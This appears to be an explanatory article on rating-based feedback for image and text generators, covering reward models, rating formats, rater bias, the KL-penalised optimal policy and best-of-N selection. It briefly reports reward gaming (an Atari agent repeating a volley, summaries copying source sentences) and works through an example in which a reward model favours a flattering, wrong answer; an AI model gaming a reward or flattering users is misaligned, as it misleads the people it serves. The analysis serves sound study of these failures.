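# Rating-based feedback for steering image and text generators toward user preferences

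## What rating-based feedback is and what it can change

In rating-based feedback, people judge the outputs of a generative model, an AI system that writes text or makes images, and developers use those judgements to change what the model produces next. A rating is one person's recorded judgement of one output, such as a thumbs up or down, a heart, a star score or a position on a slider. A comparison is a person's choice of the best of two or more outputs for the same prompt. Companies also collect behavioural signals, which are user actions they interpret as judgements, such as continuing a chat or coming back the next day. Depending on how developers use this feedback, it changes outputs for every user or only for the person who gave it.

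*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole process, from collecting ratings to changing the images. Some 200 people each scored about 365 AI-generated images on a slider from "bad" to "excellent". The researchers used the 70,000 ratings to train a model that predicts how a given person would score a new image. They then used this model to improve ordinary prompts separately for different users. In each round, a language model wrote 20 variants of a prompt, an image generator drew them all, and the predictor scored the images for that user. The highest-scoring prompt became the starting point for the next round, up to five rounds. The resulting images differed between users, with darker lighting for one and a view from above for another. The researchers never retrained the image generator and used the ratings only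 to change its prompts.

### How the generators work

A text model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, so training can make one kind of answer more likely and another less likely without storing either.

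Most image generators are diffusion models. To build one, developers add random noise to many pictures and train a network to estimate that noise. To draw something new, the network starts from pure noise, which looks like television static. It repeatedly estimates the noise and removes a little of it, with the prompt guiding each estimate. The generator that Maerten and colleagues used took 50 such steps per picture. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so an image prompt, like a text prompt, has many possible outputs.

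### The loop

In this field, the generator being trained is called the policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs. Training on ratings shifts those probabilities toward outputs that people judge well. Because training uses far more outputs than anyone could read, developers train a second model, called a reward model, on ratings or comparisons. It predicts how well people would judge a new output and returns a single number. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a reward model and at most 60,000 human judgements for a training run in which the policy produced two million outputs.

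The reward model's predictions are reliable only for outputs that resemble the ones people judged. A policy whose outputs differ greatly from those can produce nonsense that scores high. Developers therefore keep a copy of the generator from before training on ratings, called the reference model, and penalize the policy for moving its output probabilities away from the copy's. This KL penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In one of their tasks, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the most "positive and happy" continuation of a passage from a book, and relied on the penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic.

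Put together, the parts form a loop:

1. The policy generates several outputs for each of many prompts.
2. People rate or compare the outputs.
3. Developers train the reward model to predict those judgements.
4. The policy generates more outputs, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm raises the probability of the high-scoring ones, subject to the KL penalty.
5. People judge what the changed policy now produces, and their judgements go back into the reward model.

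Some developers stop after the fourth step. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* with programs that played Atari games, using simulated judgements collected only at the start of training. On Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same volley indefinitely. The harm depends on the task. Ziegler and colleagues found that fresh judgements helped with summaries but made no difference to simple changes of style.

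### Better liked on average, or fitted to one person

Developers use rating-based feedback to make a model's outputs appeal more to people in general or to suit them to a particular person. A pooled reward model, which gives an output the same score whoever the user is, is enough for the first purpose. But if Ana prefers the first of two pictures and Ben prefers the second, a pooled model has to be wrong about one of them. A personalised reward model can in principle be right about both, because its score depends on which user is judging. On pairs that divided raters, the personalised model of Maerten and colleagues predicted the right order 61% of the time for people in its training data and 55% for new people, compared with 50% for guessing.

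The same researchers ran a test that separated the two purposes. Six of their original raters made 7,650 choices between pairs of pictures without knowing how they were produced. The researchers converted these choices into scores on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. Pictures from the original prompts scored 1016, pictures optimised for another participant scored 1038, and pictures optimised for the person viewing them scored 1065. Of the 49 points gained, 22 came from pictures that people liked better regardless of whom they were meant for. The other 27 came from fitting the individual, a small advantage that corresponds to winning about 54% of the time under the usual Elo formula. The test covered only 18 prompts and six people whose ratings the model already had.

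An older meaning of "personalisation" in image generation is teaching a generator to draw a particular dog, face or object from a few example pictures, typically three to five. DreamBooth and Textual Inversion, both from 2022, do this. Textual Inversion learns a new "word" for the subject, while DreamBooth retrains the generator itself. Both methods optimise for reproducing the example pictures and use no ratings. The generator can then draw the user's dog on a beach, but it has no information about whether the user prefers beaches at sunset or in flat grey light.

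### Where a rating can act

A developer can use ratings to change a model's weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. This is the fourth step of the loop, and it changes the model for every user unless the developer keeps separate weights, or a small add-on to them, for each person.

A developer can also leave the generator's weights unchanged and use the reward model to choose among finished outputs. In best-of-N, the generator produces N outputs and the system keeps the one with the highest reward-model score, which takes N times the computation of generating a single output. Researchers also use this method to study reward models. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 answers to each test prompt from the chatbot model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to see which kinds of answer a reward model would score highest.

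Personalised systems often store a person's ratings as a user embedding, a list of numbers that represents their preferences. The embedding has an effect only when another component, usually a reward model, takes it as an input. New users have no embedding yet, so Maerten and colleagues made one for each newcomer from 15 rated images. They found the five existing users with the most similar tastes in images and averaged those users' embeddings, giving closer matches more weight.

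Finally, feedback can change the text that goes into the generator. The opening experiment searched for a better prompt by trial and error. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes training the language model that writes the prompts, so that it favours prompts whose pictures a personalised reward model chose. Chatbots can also carry a written note about the user from one session to the next. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested such notes with 992 people over five days. For some participants the note summarised their earlier conversations, and for others it summarised their answers to a questionnaire. No ratings went into these notes, but a developer could add a record of which answers a user had marked up or down. A user can read such a note and ask for it to be deleted, whereas removing one person's influence from a model's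 weights is much harder. Notes may produce worse responses than fine-tuning, however. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kirk and colleagues in which users liked responses from models fine-tuned on preference data better than responses from models given user information in the prompt.

### Origins

Researchers had been training small systems on human feedback since at least 2009. Christiano and colleagues made the approach work for deep neural networks by asking people to compare video clips one or two seconds long and fitting a reward model to the answers. They trained a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in less than an hour, instead of writing a formula for a good backflip. Two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a language model already trained on a large body of web text. Labellers preferred the resulting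 summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles, but the model was mostly copying whole sentences from the source. The labellers had been told to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are quick to check. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then applied the method to a commercial product. They hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank outputs, and used this data to train InstructGPT. Labellers preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Developers now add much synthetic training data, but Sharma and colleagues still describe human feedback as central to this stage of training.

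Recommender systems, which choose the next video or post for a user, started from behavioural data and reached a similar design. Most of them predict whether a particular user will engage with a particular item, for instance by clicking on it. A product's engagement is this behaviour added up over all users, meaning how many people use it, how often and how much. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, point out that a person may reply to a post out of anger or watch a video out of temptation, and *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) also treats engagement signals as imperfect indicators of value. YouTube learned this in stages, as Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering there, recounted in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). Clicks rewarded misleading thumbnails, so in 2012 the company added watch time, and views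 immediately fell by 20%. But watch time included hours that people regretted. YouTube then began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and trained a model on the answers to predict how everyone else would have rated them. This model is effectively a reward model, although it selects among existing videos rather than generating new ones.

### Approval now, endorsement later, accuracy and safety

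A rating usually records what a person approves of when they see an output. They may judge it differently after acting on it or checking it, and people usually mean that later judgment when they ask whether an output was any good. Accuracy is a separate matter, since a user may never find out that a statement is false. Safety, meaning whether the output leads to harm to the user or someone else, is also separate. For a picture of a glasshouse full of plants, approval may be nearly all there is to measure. By contrast, *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman who asked ChatGPT about a workplace policy and emailed the answer to her colleagues with complete confidence. One of them told her that the policy was no longer in force, and she lowered her rating after checking.

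Their study asked eight people to rate chatbot conversations immediately and again after a related event, on average 44 hours later. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 went down. The sample was tiny, and more than two-thirds of the conversations were about homework. Trust was the only one of five measures to change significantly (p = 0.045), and the change would not have been significant after correcting for five tests. The study makes it plausible that people's later ratings differ from their first ones, but gives little idea of how much.

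Sharma and colleagues had far more data, over 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumb up or down. An automated classifier picked out those in which a user appeared to have acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, or to have adopted its value judgements. Users often expressed regret in these conversations, which received fewer thumbs-up than average. Conversations in which a user appeared to have adopted a false belief received more than average. The data are observational and come only from people who chose to rate, but the pattern makes sense because people who have come to believe something false have not noticed anything to regret.

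*What are you optimizing for?* (2021) proposes that recommender systems optimise for "informed and deliberative preferences". This would bring the training signal closer to what people endorse later, but it would help with accuracy only to the extent that they are well informed. YouTube acknowledges that viewers may report being very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, the company therefore has trained evaluators judge the quality of videos and channels, and their assessments overrule the satisfaction scores.

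## Collecting ratings: what to ask, whom to ask and how to clean the answers

A reward model cannot learn a distinction that raters had no way to express, and its scores reflect the tastes of the people who answered. Developers therefore have to decide what to ask and whom to ask before training. The common rating formats differ in how much work they take and in the problems they tend to cause.

| Format | Effort | What it records | Typical distortion |
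|---|---|---|---|
| Thumb | One click | Good or bad | Few people click, and they disagree about what they are rating |
| Star score | One click, with a choice among five levels | Degree of approval | Harsh and generous raters use the scale differently |
| Slider | A finer judgement of degree | Degree of approval in small steps | As for stars, and small gaps may mean nothing |
| Comparison | Taking in two outputs | Which is better, but not whether either is good | A forced choice hides ties |
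| Separate qualities | One judgement per quality | Reasons for the verdict | The developer may ask about the wrong qualities |
| Written comment | The most | The fault, and sometimes the remedy | Comments are rare and often vague |
| Behavioural signal | None | What the user did next | The same action can have several causes |

### Choosing a format

Commercial products usually ask for a thumbs up or down. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) worked with eBay on *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*. They examined 40 products with generative features and found that 32 asked users for feedback. They then tried out designs on 13 eBay users, most of whom preferred thumbs to the alternatives. The users found a five-star scale unclear and too fine, and one said it had "too many shades of gray". But they disagreed about what a thumb referred to, even on a screen with a single generated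 item. Some thought they were rating that item, and others thought they were rating the whole feature. When the researchers asked them to imagine a serious problem, such as a harmful response, some ignored the thumbs and looked for a way to report it. A count of thumbs down may therefore miss the complaints that matter most for safety.

Asking users to compare two outputs removes the need for a rating scale. For *MusicRL*, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) gave users of a Google music generator two clips for every prompt and let them award a trophy to one. The researchers gave no instructions because they wanted people's overall taste, not their opinion of particular musical qualities. They kept only the choices of users who had played both clips, which left 300,000 comparisons. However, a trophy does not show whether the winning clip was any good, and comparing long written answers doubles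 the reading.

Comparisons may also favour style over substance. *Pairwise or Pointwise* (2025) tested this with language models as judges, telling them to consider only how well an answer followed its instructions. When the judges chose between two answers, they leaned toward assertive, long-winded and flattering ones and seldom declared a tie. When they scored answers one at a time, they more often gave equally good answers the same score. People may not behave like these judges, but a side-by-side view plausibly draws anyone's attention to the most visible differences, which are often in style.

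Written comments can carry far more information, but most carry little. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, quote typical comments from chat logs, such as "wrong" and "The flow is not natural". They interviewed 16 regular chatbot users and traced the problem to four barriers, which they call common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. They then built a chat interface with six aids to address them. In a test with 20 people, the interface drew more frequent and more useful feedback than ChatGPT did.

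A list of preset complaints is a simpler aid, and most of the eBay users liked it. But the list influences which faults users report. In the products Frik and colleagues examined, the lists always covered output quality, such as accuracy and relevance, but only sometimes covered harm, bias or offensive content.

Behavioural signals require no extra effort from the user, but they are harder to interpret. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe in *CharacterFlywheel* how Meta recorded whether users of its character chatbots carried on within ten minutes of a reply. A user who stops may be bored or may have got what they wanted. Partly for this reason, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses heart reactions, which are sparse but hard to misread.

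### Finer questions about images

*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested the expectation that a reward model learns more from ratings of several qualities than from one overall rating. The study used about 5,000 AI-generated images. Nine people had scored each image from 1 to 4 for how well it would suit a purpose, such as a phone background or a T-shirt. The researchers averaged these scores and trained a coarse reward model to predict the average directly.

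The fine-grained models first predicted up to twelve separate qualities, then combined the predictions into one score by simple weighting. Eight of the qualities concerned the picture itself, such as whether it was distorted, bright or funny, and the other four concerned its match to the prompt. AI models supplied these twelve scores, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about asking people for them.

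The coarse model predicted people's verdicts on unseen images better than the fine-grained ones did. Its ratings were also much cheaper to collect, since twelve extra answers per image cost twelve times as much as one if every answer costs the same. The researchers then used each type of model to select the top-scoring images from a newly generated set and asked people to choose between the selections. The coarse model's selection won 25.6% of the votes and the fine-grained model's 24.9%, while in the remaining 49.5% people were unsure. Neither type of model therefore had a clear advantage on the new images.

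Questions about single qualities often produced no usable answer. People were unsure which image was funnier 98.6% of the time and which was more disturbing 83.2% of the time. They were least often unsure about distortion, at 31.3%. People took an average of 53 seconds to make an overall choice and 186 seconds to answer all eight separate questions.

A second experiment suggests why the extra detail did not help. Collins and colleagues labelled images good or bad using an invented rule based on whether they were photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A fine-grained model trained on those three qualities beat the coarse model. Adding the other qualities helped little, and a model trained only on the other qualities did far worse. Fine-grained feedback can therefore work if the developer knows which qualities people's verdicts depend on. The researchers did not know this for real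 verdicts, and the AI-supplied scores may not have matched what people saw. On a fixed budget, it makes sense to ask for an overall verdict first and add a separate question only if its answer has its own use, such as finding distorted images.

### Paid annotators and volunteers

Developers can instruct paid annotators and choose which outputs they see. Meta's annotators see a description of the chatbot's character, the conversation so far and one or more candidate replies. Depending on the task, they answer questions about a reply, rank two replies by how engaging they are, or rewrite a poor one. They are always asked whether the reply is a needless refusal and whether it is a stock phrase. Meta also filters the pairs by differences in length and emoji count, so that the reward model does not learn to score those instead of quality.

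Cideron and colleagues argue that paid annotators are a poor substitute for users. Many live in different countries from the users and have different musical tastes. They are paid to follow instructions, whereas users want something to listen to. Their judgements are also expensive, and the datasets often contain fewer than 100,000 of them. The researchers argue these points rather than measuring them, but in one small, relevant check they judged 156 of the users' pairs themselves and agreed with the users only 60% of the time. They cite agreement of 73–77% for judgements of text summaries.

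Users, however, seldom rate anything. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%) and in 2% of conversations. People report rating far more often. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, and 76% said they had used the thumbs. Of those, 53% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. The survey was not representative and covered a different product, but the gap is wide enough to be a reason to measure rating rates from logs rather than by asking users.

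People who give ratings differ from those who don't. In the survey, daily users were somewhat more likely to give thumbs, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments. Of the 78 respondents who had never given feedback, 35% had not known they could. Microsoft warns in its design guidance that people with moderate views tend to stay silent. The interface can also introduce bias. Nearly all the products that Frik and colleagues examined asked for negative feedback, but far fewer asked for positive feedback, or asked for it in as much detail.

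This selection can distort the ratings. Suppose 1,000 people see an answer, and 900 are content while 100 are annoyed. If one in 20 of the annoyed people clicks thumbs down and one in 300 of the contented people clicks thumbs up, the developer receives five thumbs down and three up. Most of the ratings are negative, although 90% of the users were content. With ten times as many users, the totals would be 50 and 30, which are just as misleading. A better remedy is to survey a random sample of users, as YouTube does, and to track who does not reply.

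### Learning from what users type next

Because users so rarely give a thumbs up or down, researchers also search chat logs for messages in which users react to the previous answer. How many they find depends on what they count as feedback. In WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, *WildFeedback* (2024) found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 12.8% of conversations with more than one turn. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) used a broad definition that includes rephrased requests, and found feedback in 485 of the first 1,000 such conversations. Praise is scarce in these logs. *WildReward* (2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from the same collection, and the model labelled 17% negative, 1% positive and the rest neutral.

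Users rarely praise a chatbot, and the praise they do give can be misleading. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that praise tended to follow prompts that were slightly more toxic than average. When they read the conversations, they saw users praising the chatbot for complying with improper requests, sometimes to coax it further.

Complaints have the opposite fault, since some users object when a chatbot rightly refuses. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such complaints in a training set of 186,000 examples. With the correction, their reward model scored the proper refusal higher in 90.4% of test cases, compared with 28.5% without it. On harmless requests, however, the corrected model scored the helpful answer higher only 72.0% of the time, compared with 97.0% for the uncorrected one. Correcting 0.3% of the data can therefore change a reward model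 substantially, and a developer should test the effect both on requests that the chatbot should refuse and on harmless ones.

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of feedback improves a chatbot. Liu and colleagues first trained two small language models, Mistral and Vicuna, to favour answers that users had praised over answers they had criticised. Mistral improved, though sometimes only slightly on harder questions. Vicuna barely changed on short questions and got worse on harder ones. Liu and colleagues then had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite the criticised answers after seeing the user's complaint, and trained on the rewrites. With rewrites from WildChat data, Vicuna scored 6.86 on a test of short questions, compared with 6.38 when it was trained on answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote to the same prompts without seeing the complaints. On a test of longer and harder questions,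 Vicuna scored 23.4 with the rewrites and 28.0 with the fresh answers. One possible explanation they offer is that learning to guess unstated wishes makes a model less likely to follow explicit instructions.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the AI judges that score such experiments. They had models revise 1,000 criticised answers with and without seeing the complaint. A strong model addressed the complaint in 89% of cases when it saw it and 70% when it did not, compared with 53% and 26% for a small model. When only the revision made with feedback addressed the complaint, an AI judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the strong model and 54% for the small one.

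The argument is reasonable, but these figures are not very reliable. Another AI model classified whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, and on real conversations its labels agreed poorly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The evidence is stronger for answers in which the researchers had planted an error, with a kappa of 0.81. In those answers, the small model fixed 78% of the errors with feedback and 43% without.

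In the same paper, a language model classified only 47.9% of the complaints as ones that would apply to everyone who asked the same question. Many of the others reflected the particular user's preferences, as when someone asked for a pasta recipe and then said that it should be vegan. Such complaints are noise when training a pooled reward model but necessary for training a personalised one.

### Harsh and generous raters

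People also use the same scale differently. Suppose a harsh rater gives output A a 3 and output B a 2, while a generous rater gives B a 5 and C a 4. The raw averages are 3 for A, 3.5 for B and 4 for C, so C ranks first, even though the harsh rater preferred A to B and the generous rater preferred B to C. The usual correction is to subtract each rater's own mean, which is 2.5 for the harsh rater and 4.5 for the generous one. A then scores +0.5, B averages 0 and C scores −0.5, so A ranks first.

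This correction assumes that every rater saw outputs of the same average quality, so that a low mean reflects only harshness. That is reasonable if each rater scores many randomly drawn outputs, but doubtful if each scores only two. In this example, output B provides a check because both people rated it. The generous rater scored it three points higher. If that is the true difference in severity, the harsh rater's 3 for A is equivalent to a 6 from the generous rater, and A leads C by two points. Subtracting means gave a lead of only one point because the harsh rater had seen the better pair of outputs. Developers can avoid this error by having all raters score some of the same outputs and estimating quality and severity together.

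Both calculations also assume that the two people have the same taste, but the generous rater may just like B more. Separating generosity from taste takes several shared outputs, because a harsh rater marks nearly everything down, while a difference in taste varies from one output to the next. A personalised reward model should preserve that difference in taste.

Subtracting each user's mean rating fails for volunteers who click only when they are annoyed. If a user gives ten thumbs down and no thumbs up, the mean equals each rating, so the correction turns all ten into zeros. Comparisons avoid the problem of severity because the same person judges both outputs. Here, comparisons would have put A above B and B above C without any correction.

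### When annotators disagree

Some developers pay several people to judge the same pair and keep only the pairs on which they agree. Nie and colleagues tested whether this is worth the money. For each pair of chatbot replies sampled from user conversations, three annotators independently chose the more engaging one. The researchers built three training sets. The first contained only the unanimous pairs, the second every judgement, including contradictory ones, and the third each pair once, with one of its three judgements picked at random. They measured how often the reward models trained on each set agreed with annotators on two test sets.

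| Training data | Test on one random judgement per pair | Test on unanimous pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline without this training | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All judgements | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random judgement per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

These figures are for reward models that score each reply separately. Models that read both replies together showed a similar pattern. Training improved their results on the unanimous test by about four points, whichever data the researchers used, but most of that improvement did not show up on the random test.

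The reason is that disagreement affects training and testing differently. In training, contradictory judgements push the model in opposite directions and largely cancel out, while shared preferences add up over many pairs. In testing, if people are evenly split on a pair, even a perfect model will match a randomly chosen judgement only half the time. Suppose half the test pairs are evenly split, and a model improves from 67% to 71% on the other half. Its overall score rises only from 58.5% to 60.5%, which is easy to mistake for noise. A builder with a limited budget should therefore pay for repeated judgements on the test set first. Agreement may still help in training, since the experiment's unanimous set was also smaller, and having fewer examples may have offset the benefit of cleaner ones.

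Nie and colleagues caution that factual tasks may need stricter agreement. Whether a response is engaging is a matter of taste, so an annotator who disagrees with the others is not wrong. On a factual question, annotators can all make the same mistake, for example because a false answer sounds confident. These errors do not cancel out, and collecting more of them makes the model worse. Even unanimous agreement does not help much if none of the annotators looked anything up.

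### What to record

Some facts about a set of ratings, such as the exact wording of the question, are hard to reconstruct later. When Frik and colleagues labelled a comment box "Do you have any other feedback? (Optional)", some participants thought it was only for problems missing from the list above it. Meta kept its annotation guidelines nearly constant between batches, and Nie and colleagues say this is why adding new batches did not make the reward model worse on old ones.

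When people are asked also matters. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) describes a browser tool that lets people rate each reply as it arrives or the whole conversation afterwards. Rating each reply shows which one was at fault, while a later rating can reflect how things turned out. ChatGPT's interface, as Cooper and Zafiroglu described it, did not let users change a rating after learning more. A better system would accept the new rating and keep the old one, with the date of each.

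Developers also need a rule for ties. Half the votes in the image comparisons of Collins and colleagues were "unsure", and a forced choice would have made many of them random. Discarding ties is no better. If 90 of 100 raters see no difference between two outputs and ten prefer the first, the first output ends up with a win rate of 100%. Where voting is optional, as with the music clips, a missing vote could mean that both were equally good, that both were bad or that the rater was interrupted. Separate buttons for "about the same" and "both bad" would distinguish at least the first two.

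A builder should log every output that users saw, whether or not anyone rated it, along with the language, the device and how often the person uses the product. Without this log, the builder can't tell which users are missing from the ratings. Frik and colleagues found products that let people give feedback in the web version but not in the mobile version. Other users are missing because they have stopped using the product. Among the Google developers, those whose messages were more negative in the first month were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the second (a correlation of 0.15). If a product loses its unhappiest users this way, its average rating can rise even if the outputs stay the same.

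## Turning ratings into a training objective

To train a reward model, a developer needs a loss, a formula that measures how far the model's predictions are from people's judgements. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss. The choice of loss determines what the resulting score means and what a developer can safely do with it.

In the formulas below, y is an output for some prompt, r(y) is the reward model's score for it, and log is the natural logarithm. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. For example, σ(0) is 50%, σ(1) is 73% and σ(−1) is 27%.

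| Data | Loss for one example | What the model estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Score s, as a number | (r(y) − s)² | The average score people would give |
| Score s, as an ordered category | −log P(s) | The probability of each score |
| Thumb or other yes/no signal | −log σ(r(y)) if it occurred, −log(1 − σ(r(y))) if not | The probability of the signal |
| Comparison | −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) | How much more people like one output than another |

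### Scores

Squared error pulls the predicted rating toward the mean rating. If half the raters give a picture one star and half give it five, the best prediction is three, the same as for a picture that everyone gave three. Squared error also treats the step from one star to two as equal to the step from four to five, but people may not use the scale that way.

An ordered-category loss does not assume equal steps between star levels. The model assigns each output y a position r(y) on a line and learns four cut points that divide the line into five star levels. The probability of k stars or fewer is σ(c − r(y)), where c is the cut point just above level k. With cut points at −2, −1, 0 and 2, an output at position 1 has a 27% chance of five stars, a 46% chance of four and a 27% chance of three or fewer. A developer can also learn separate cut points for each rater, so that a harsh rater's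 three stars and a generous rater's five can correspond to the same position.

### Thumbs and rare signals

A model trained on thumbs ratings with cross-entropy loss estimates a probability that depends on which outputs count as examples. At Meta, Nie and colleagues labelled a response 1 if the user reacted in a given way and 0 otherwise, so responses with no reaction counted as negative examples. In the earlier example, 900 of 1,000 people were content, but the developer received three thumbs up and five down. A model trained only on those clicks would predict a 38% chance of a thumbs-up, while a model trained on everything users saw would predict a 0.3% chance. Both figures are far below the 90% of people who were content.

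Developers often correct for rare signals too, by discarding most of the responses that lack them. Otherwise, training would waste most of its computation on those responses. If one response in 1,000 gets a heart, for example, keeping one in 111 of the other 999 leaves nine for every heart, so responses with hearts make up 1 in 10 of the training data.

The model's probabilities now describe this artificial mixture. In use, the ratio of responses without a heart to responses with one is 111 times as high as in the training data. A predicted 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, therefore corresponds to real odds of 1 to 111, which is a probability of 1/112, or about 0.9%. In general, the developer multiplies the predicted odds by the real base odds (1/999) and divides by the training base odds (1/9). Subtracting log 111, about 4.7, from r(y) makes the same correction.

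The correction never changes which output scores highest on a single signal, so a system that only picks the best of several outputs can skip it. The correction matters when the developer sets a threshold, adds the prediction to other rewards or uses the probability itself as a reward. For example, it turns predictions of 50% and 90% into 0.9% and 7.5%, so the higher prediction goes from less than twice the lower one to more than eight times it.

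A single correction for the ratio of positive to negative reactions may not be enough for a whole product. Nie and colleagues found that this ratio varied widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model can then reduce its loss by detecting the type of conversation, without getting better at distinguishing good replies from bad ones.

### Comparisons

For comparisons, most developers use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that people prefer output A to output B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function. A score gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% preference and a gap of 2 to 88%. The loss is the negative natural log of the probability assigned to the winner, so it is 0.31 if the reward model scores the winner 1 point above the loser and 1.31 if it scores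 the winner 1 point below.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, so scores on different prompts can't be compared. Nie and colleagues had this problem when they looked for prompts that their chatbot handled badly. Choosing the prompts with the lowest average scores gave them four times too many role-play and romantic conversations, because long conversations scored lower regardless of the quality of the reply. They switched to choosing prompts where the scores of several replies varied most.

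### The best policy under a KL penalty

Together, the reward model and the KL penalty determine a single best policy. Write p(y) for the probability that the policy gives an output and p₀(y) for the probability under the reference model. The usual objective is

average reward − β × KL(p, p₀),

where KL(p, p₀) is the average of log(p(y)/p₀(y)) over the policy's own outputs. The number β sets the price of moving away from the reference model. The policy that maximises this objective has an exact formula:

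q(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here Z is the sum of p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a version of it. Taking logarithms and rearranging the formula gives r(y) = β log(q(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward in the objective makes p₀ cancel, which leaves

β log Z − β × KL(p, q).

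The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when p and q are identical, so the best policy is q.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also show that, without the penalty, the best policy gives all its probability to the highest-scoring output, or shares it among outputs that tie for first. Even a perfect reward model would not prevent this loss of variety, which few people want in a chatbot.

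Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a flawed business plan, and the generator has three possible answers. The reward model has learned to score praise highly because people enjoy it and rate it well.

| Answer | Reward | Reference model | Best policy at β = 1 | Best policy at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt and correct | 0 | 50% | 35% | 6% |
| Kind and correct | 0.5 | 40% | 46% | 33% |
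| Flattering and wrong | 1 | 10% | 19% | 61% |

At β = 1, the three products p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) are 0.50, 0.66 and 0.27. They add up to 1.43, so the flattering answer has a probability of 0.27/1.43, or 19%. At β = 0.25, the reward counts four times as much in the exponent, and that probability rises to 61%. The chance of a correct answer therefore falls from 90% under p₀ to 81% at β = 1 and 39% at β = 0.25.

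The error here is in the rewards, and β determines how much damage it does. If the reward model had given the kind answer 1 and the flattering answer 0.5, the same β = 0.25 would have raised the kind answer to 95%. A weak penalty therefore helps when the rewards are right but does harm when they are wrong, and the developer can't tell from the reward model's scores whether they are right.

### Reinforcement learning

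For real text, nobody can compute q directly, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. Reinforcement learning, the fourth step of the loop, approximates q by trial and error. To apply the KL penalty, the software subtracts β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) from each answer's score before updating the policy.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm in early work, limits how far a single update can change the policy. A newer algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), generates several replies to each prompt and rewards a reply for scoring above the group's average. In an A/B test, Nie and colleagues compared GRPO with a method that learned from pairs of freshly generated replies. GRPO raised the breadth of engagement, a measure of how regularly people use the product, by 1.5% more than the other method did. The researchers suggest that GRPO gets more information out of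 each prompt because it uses the scores of all the replies.

The choice of prompts made a larger difference. Training on prompts from conversations with the latest model, instead of older versions, increased breadth by 1.6% and depth (use per active user) by 10.6%. Reinforcement learning suits developers who have recent data and can keep generating and scoring new outputs, but it is the most complicated method to run.

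### Best-of-N and training on the winners

Best-of-N doesn't change the generator, so it is a good first test of a reward model and the natural choice for anyone without access to the weights. In the business-plan example, the flattering answer wins whenever it appears among the N candidates, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9^N, or 34% for four candidates and 81% for sixteen. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so the flattering answer would win just as often if its reward were 0.51 instead of 1.

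When no two outputs tie, the KL divergence of best-of-N sampling from the reference model is log N − (N − 1)/N. This is 0.64 for N = 4 and only 5.9 for N = 1,000, so each further increase in divergence requires many more samples.

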